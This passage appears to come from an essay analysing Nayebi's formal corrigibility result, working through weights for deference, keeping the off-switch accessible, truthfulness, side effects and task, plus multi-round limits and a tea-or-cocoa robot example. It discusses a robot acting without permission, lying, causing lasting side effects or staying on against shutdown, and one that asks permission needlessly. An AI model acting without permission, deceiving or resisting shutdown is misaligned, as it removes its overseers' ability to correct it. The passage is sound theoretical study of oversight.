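For example, suppose the task score ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible penalty for a side effect is 0.1. Nayebi's conditions then allow weights of 34 for deferring, 23 for keeping the switch accessible, 22 for telling the truth, 21 for avoiding lasting side effects and 1 for the task. The deference score is +1 if the robot waits for permission and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, so acting without permission loses 2 × 34 = 68. The most it could gain is 44 on truthfulness, 21 on side effects and 2 on the task, a total of 67. It can't gain anything on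 switch access, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. The robot therefore waits, whatever it believes about θ and however unreliable the human is.

Nayebi proves that if the robot has to learn the five scores from data, or plans imperfectly, its probability of acting without permission, lying or causing a lasting side effect is at most proportional to the size of its learning and planning errors. Larger gaps between the weights lower this limit.

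The obvious drawback is that the robot asks permission for everything, including things it could safely do by itself. Nayebi proves that a robot can be corrigible and still leave people worse off on average, or benefit them without being corrigible. To show that this robot does no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human always switches it off when her information suggests that its action would be worse than shutting down. This assumption requires an attentive and competent overseer, which the weights did not.

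Fully updated deference is a problem about the future, so the single-round result doesn't fully answer it. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, but one of the conditions is very restrictive. Each of three safety margins, calculated from the gaps between the weights, has to be larger than

2Sγ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task score. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the rules for choosing weights make S more than 4.5 times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means that the robot counts a reward in the next round as less than a tenth of the same reward now.

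A robot that short-sighted would hardly need the ranking. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the drinks robot needs one morning to learn whether its user wants tea or cocoa. Staying on is worth 0.61, with 0.5 from the first morning and 0.11 from all the later ones. Letting her switch it off and make her own drinks is worth 0.78, so the robot would let her do so without any special rule. It gives later mornings too little weight for the chance to learn to be worth staying on.
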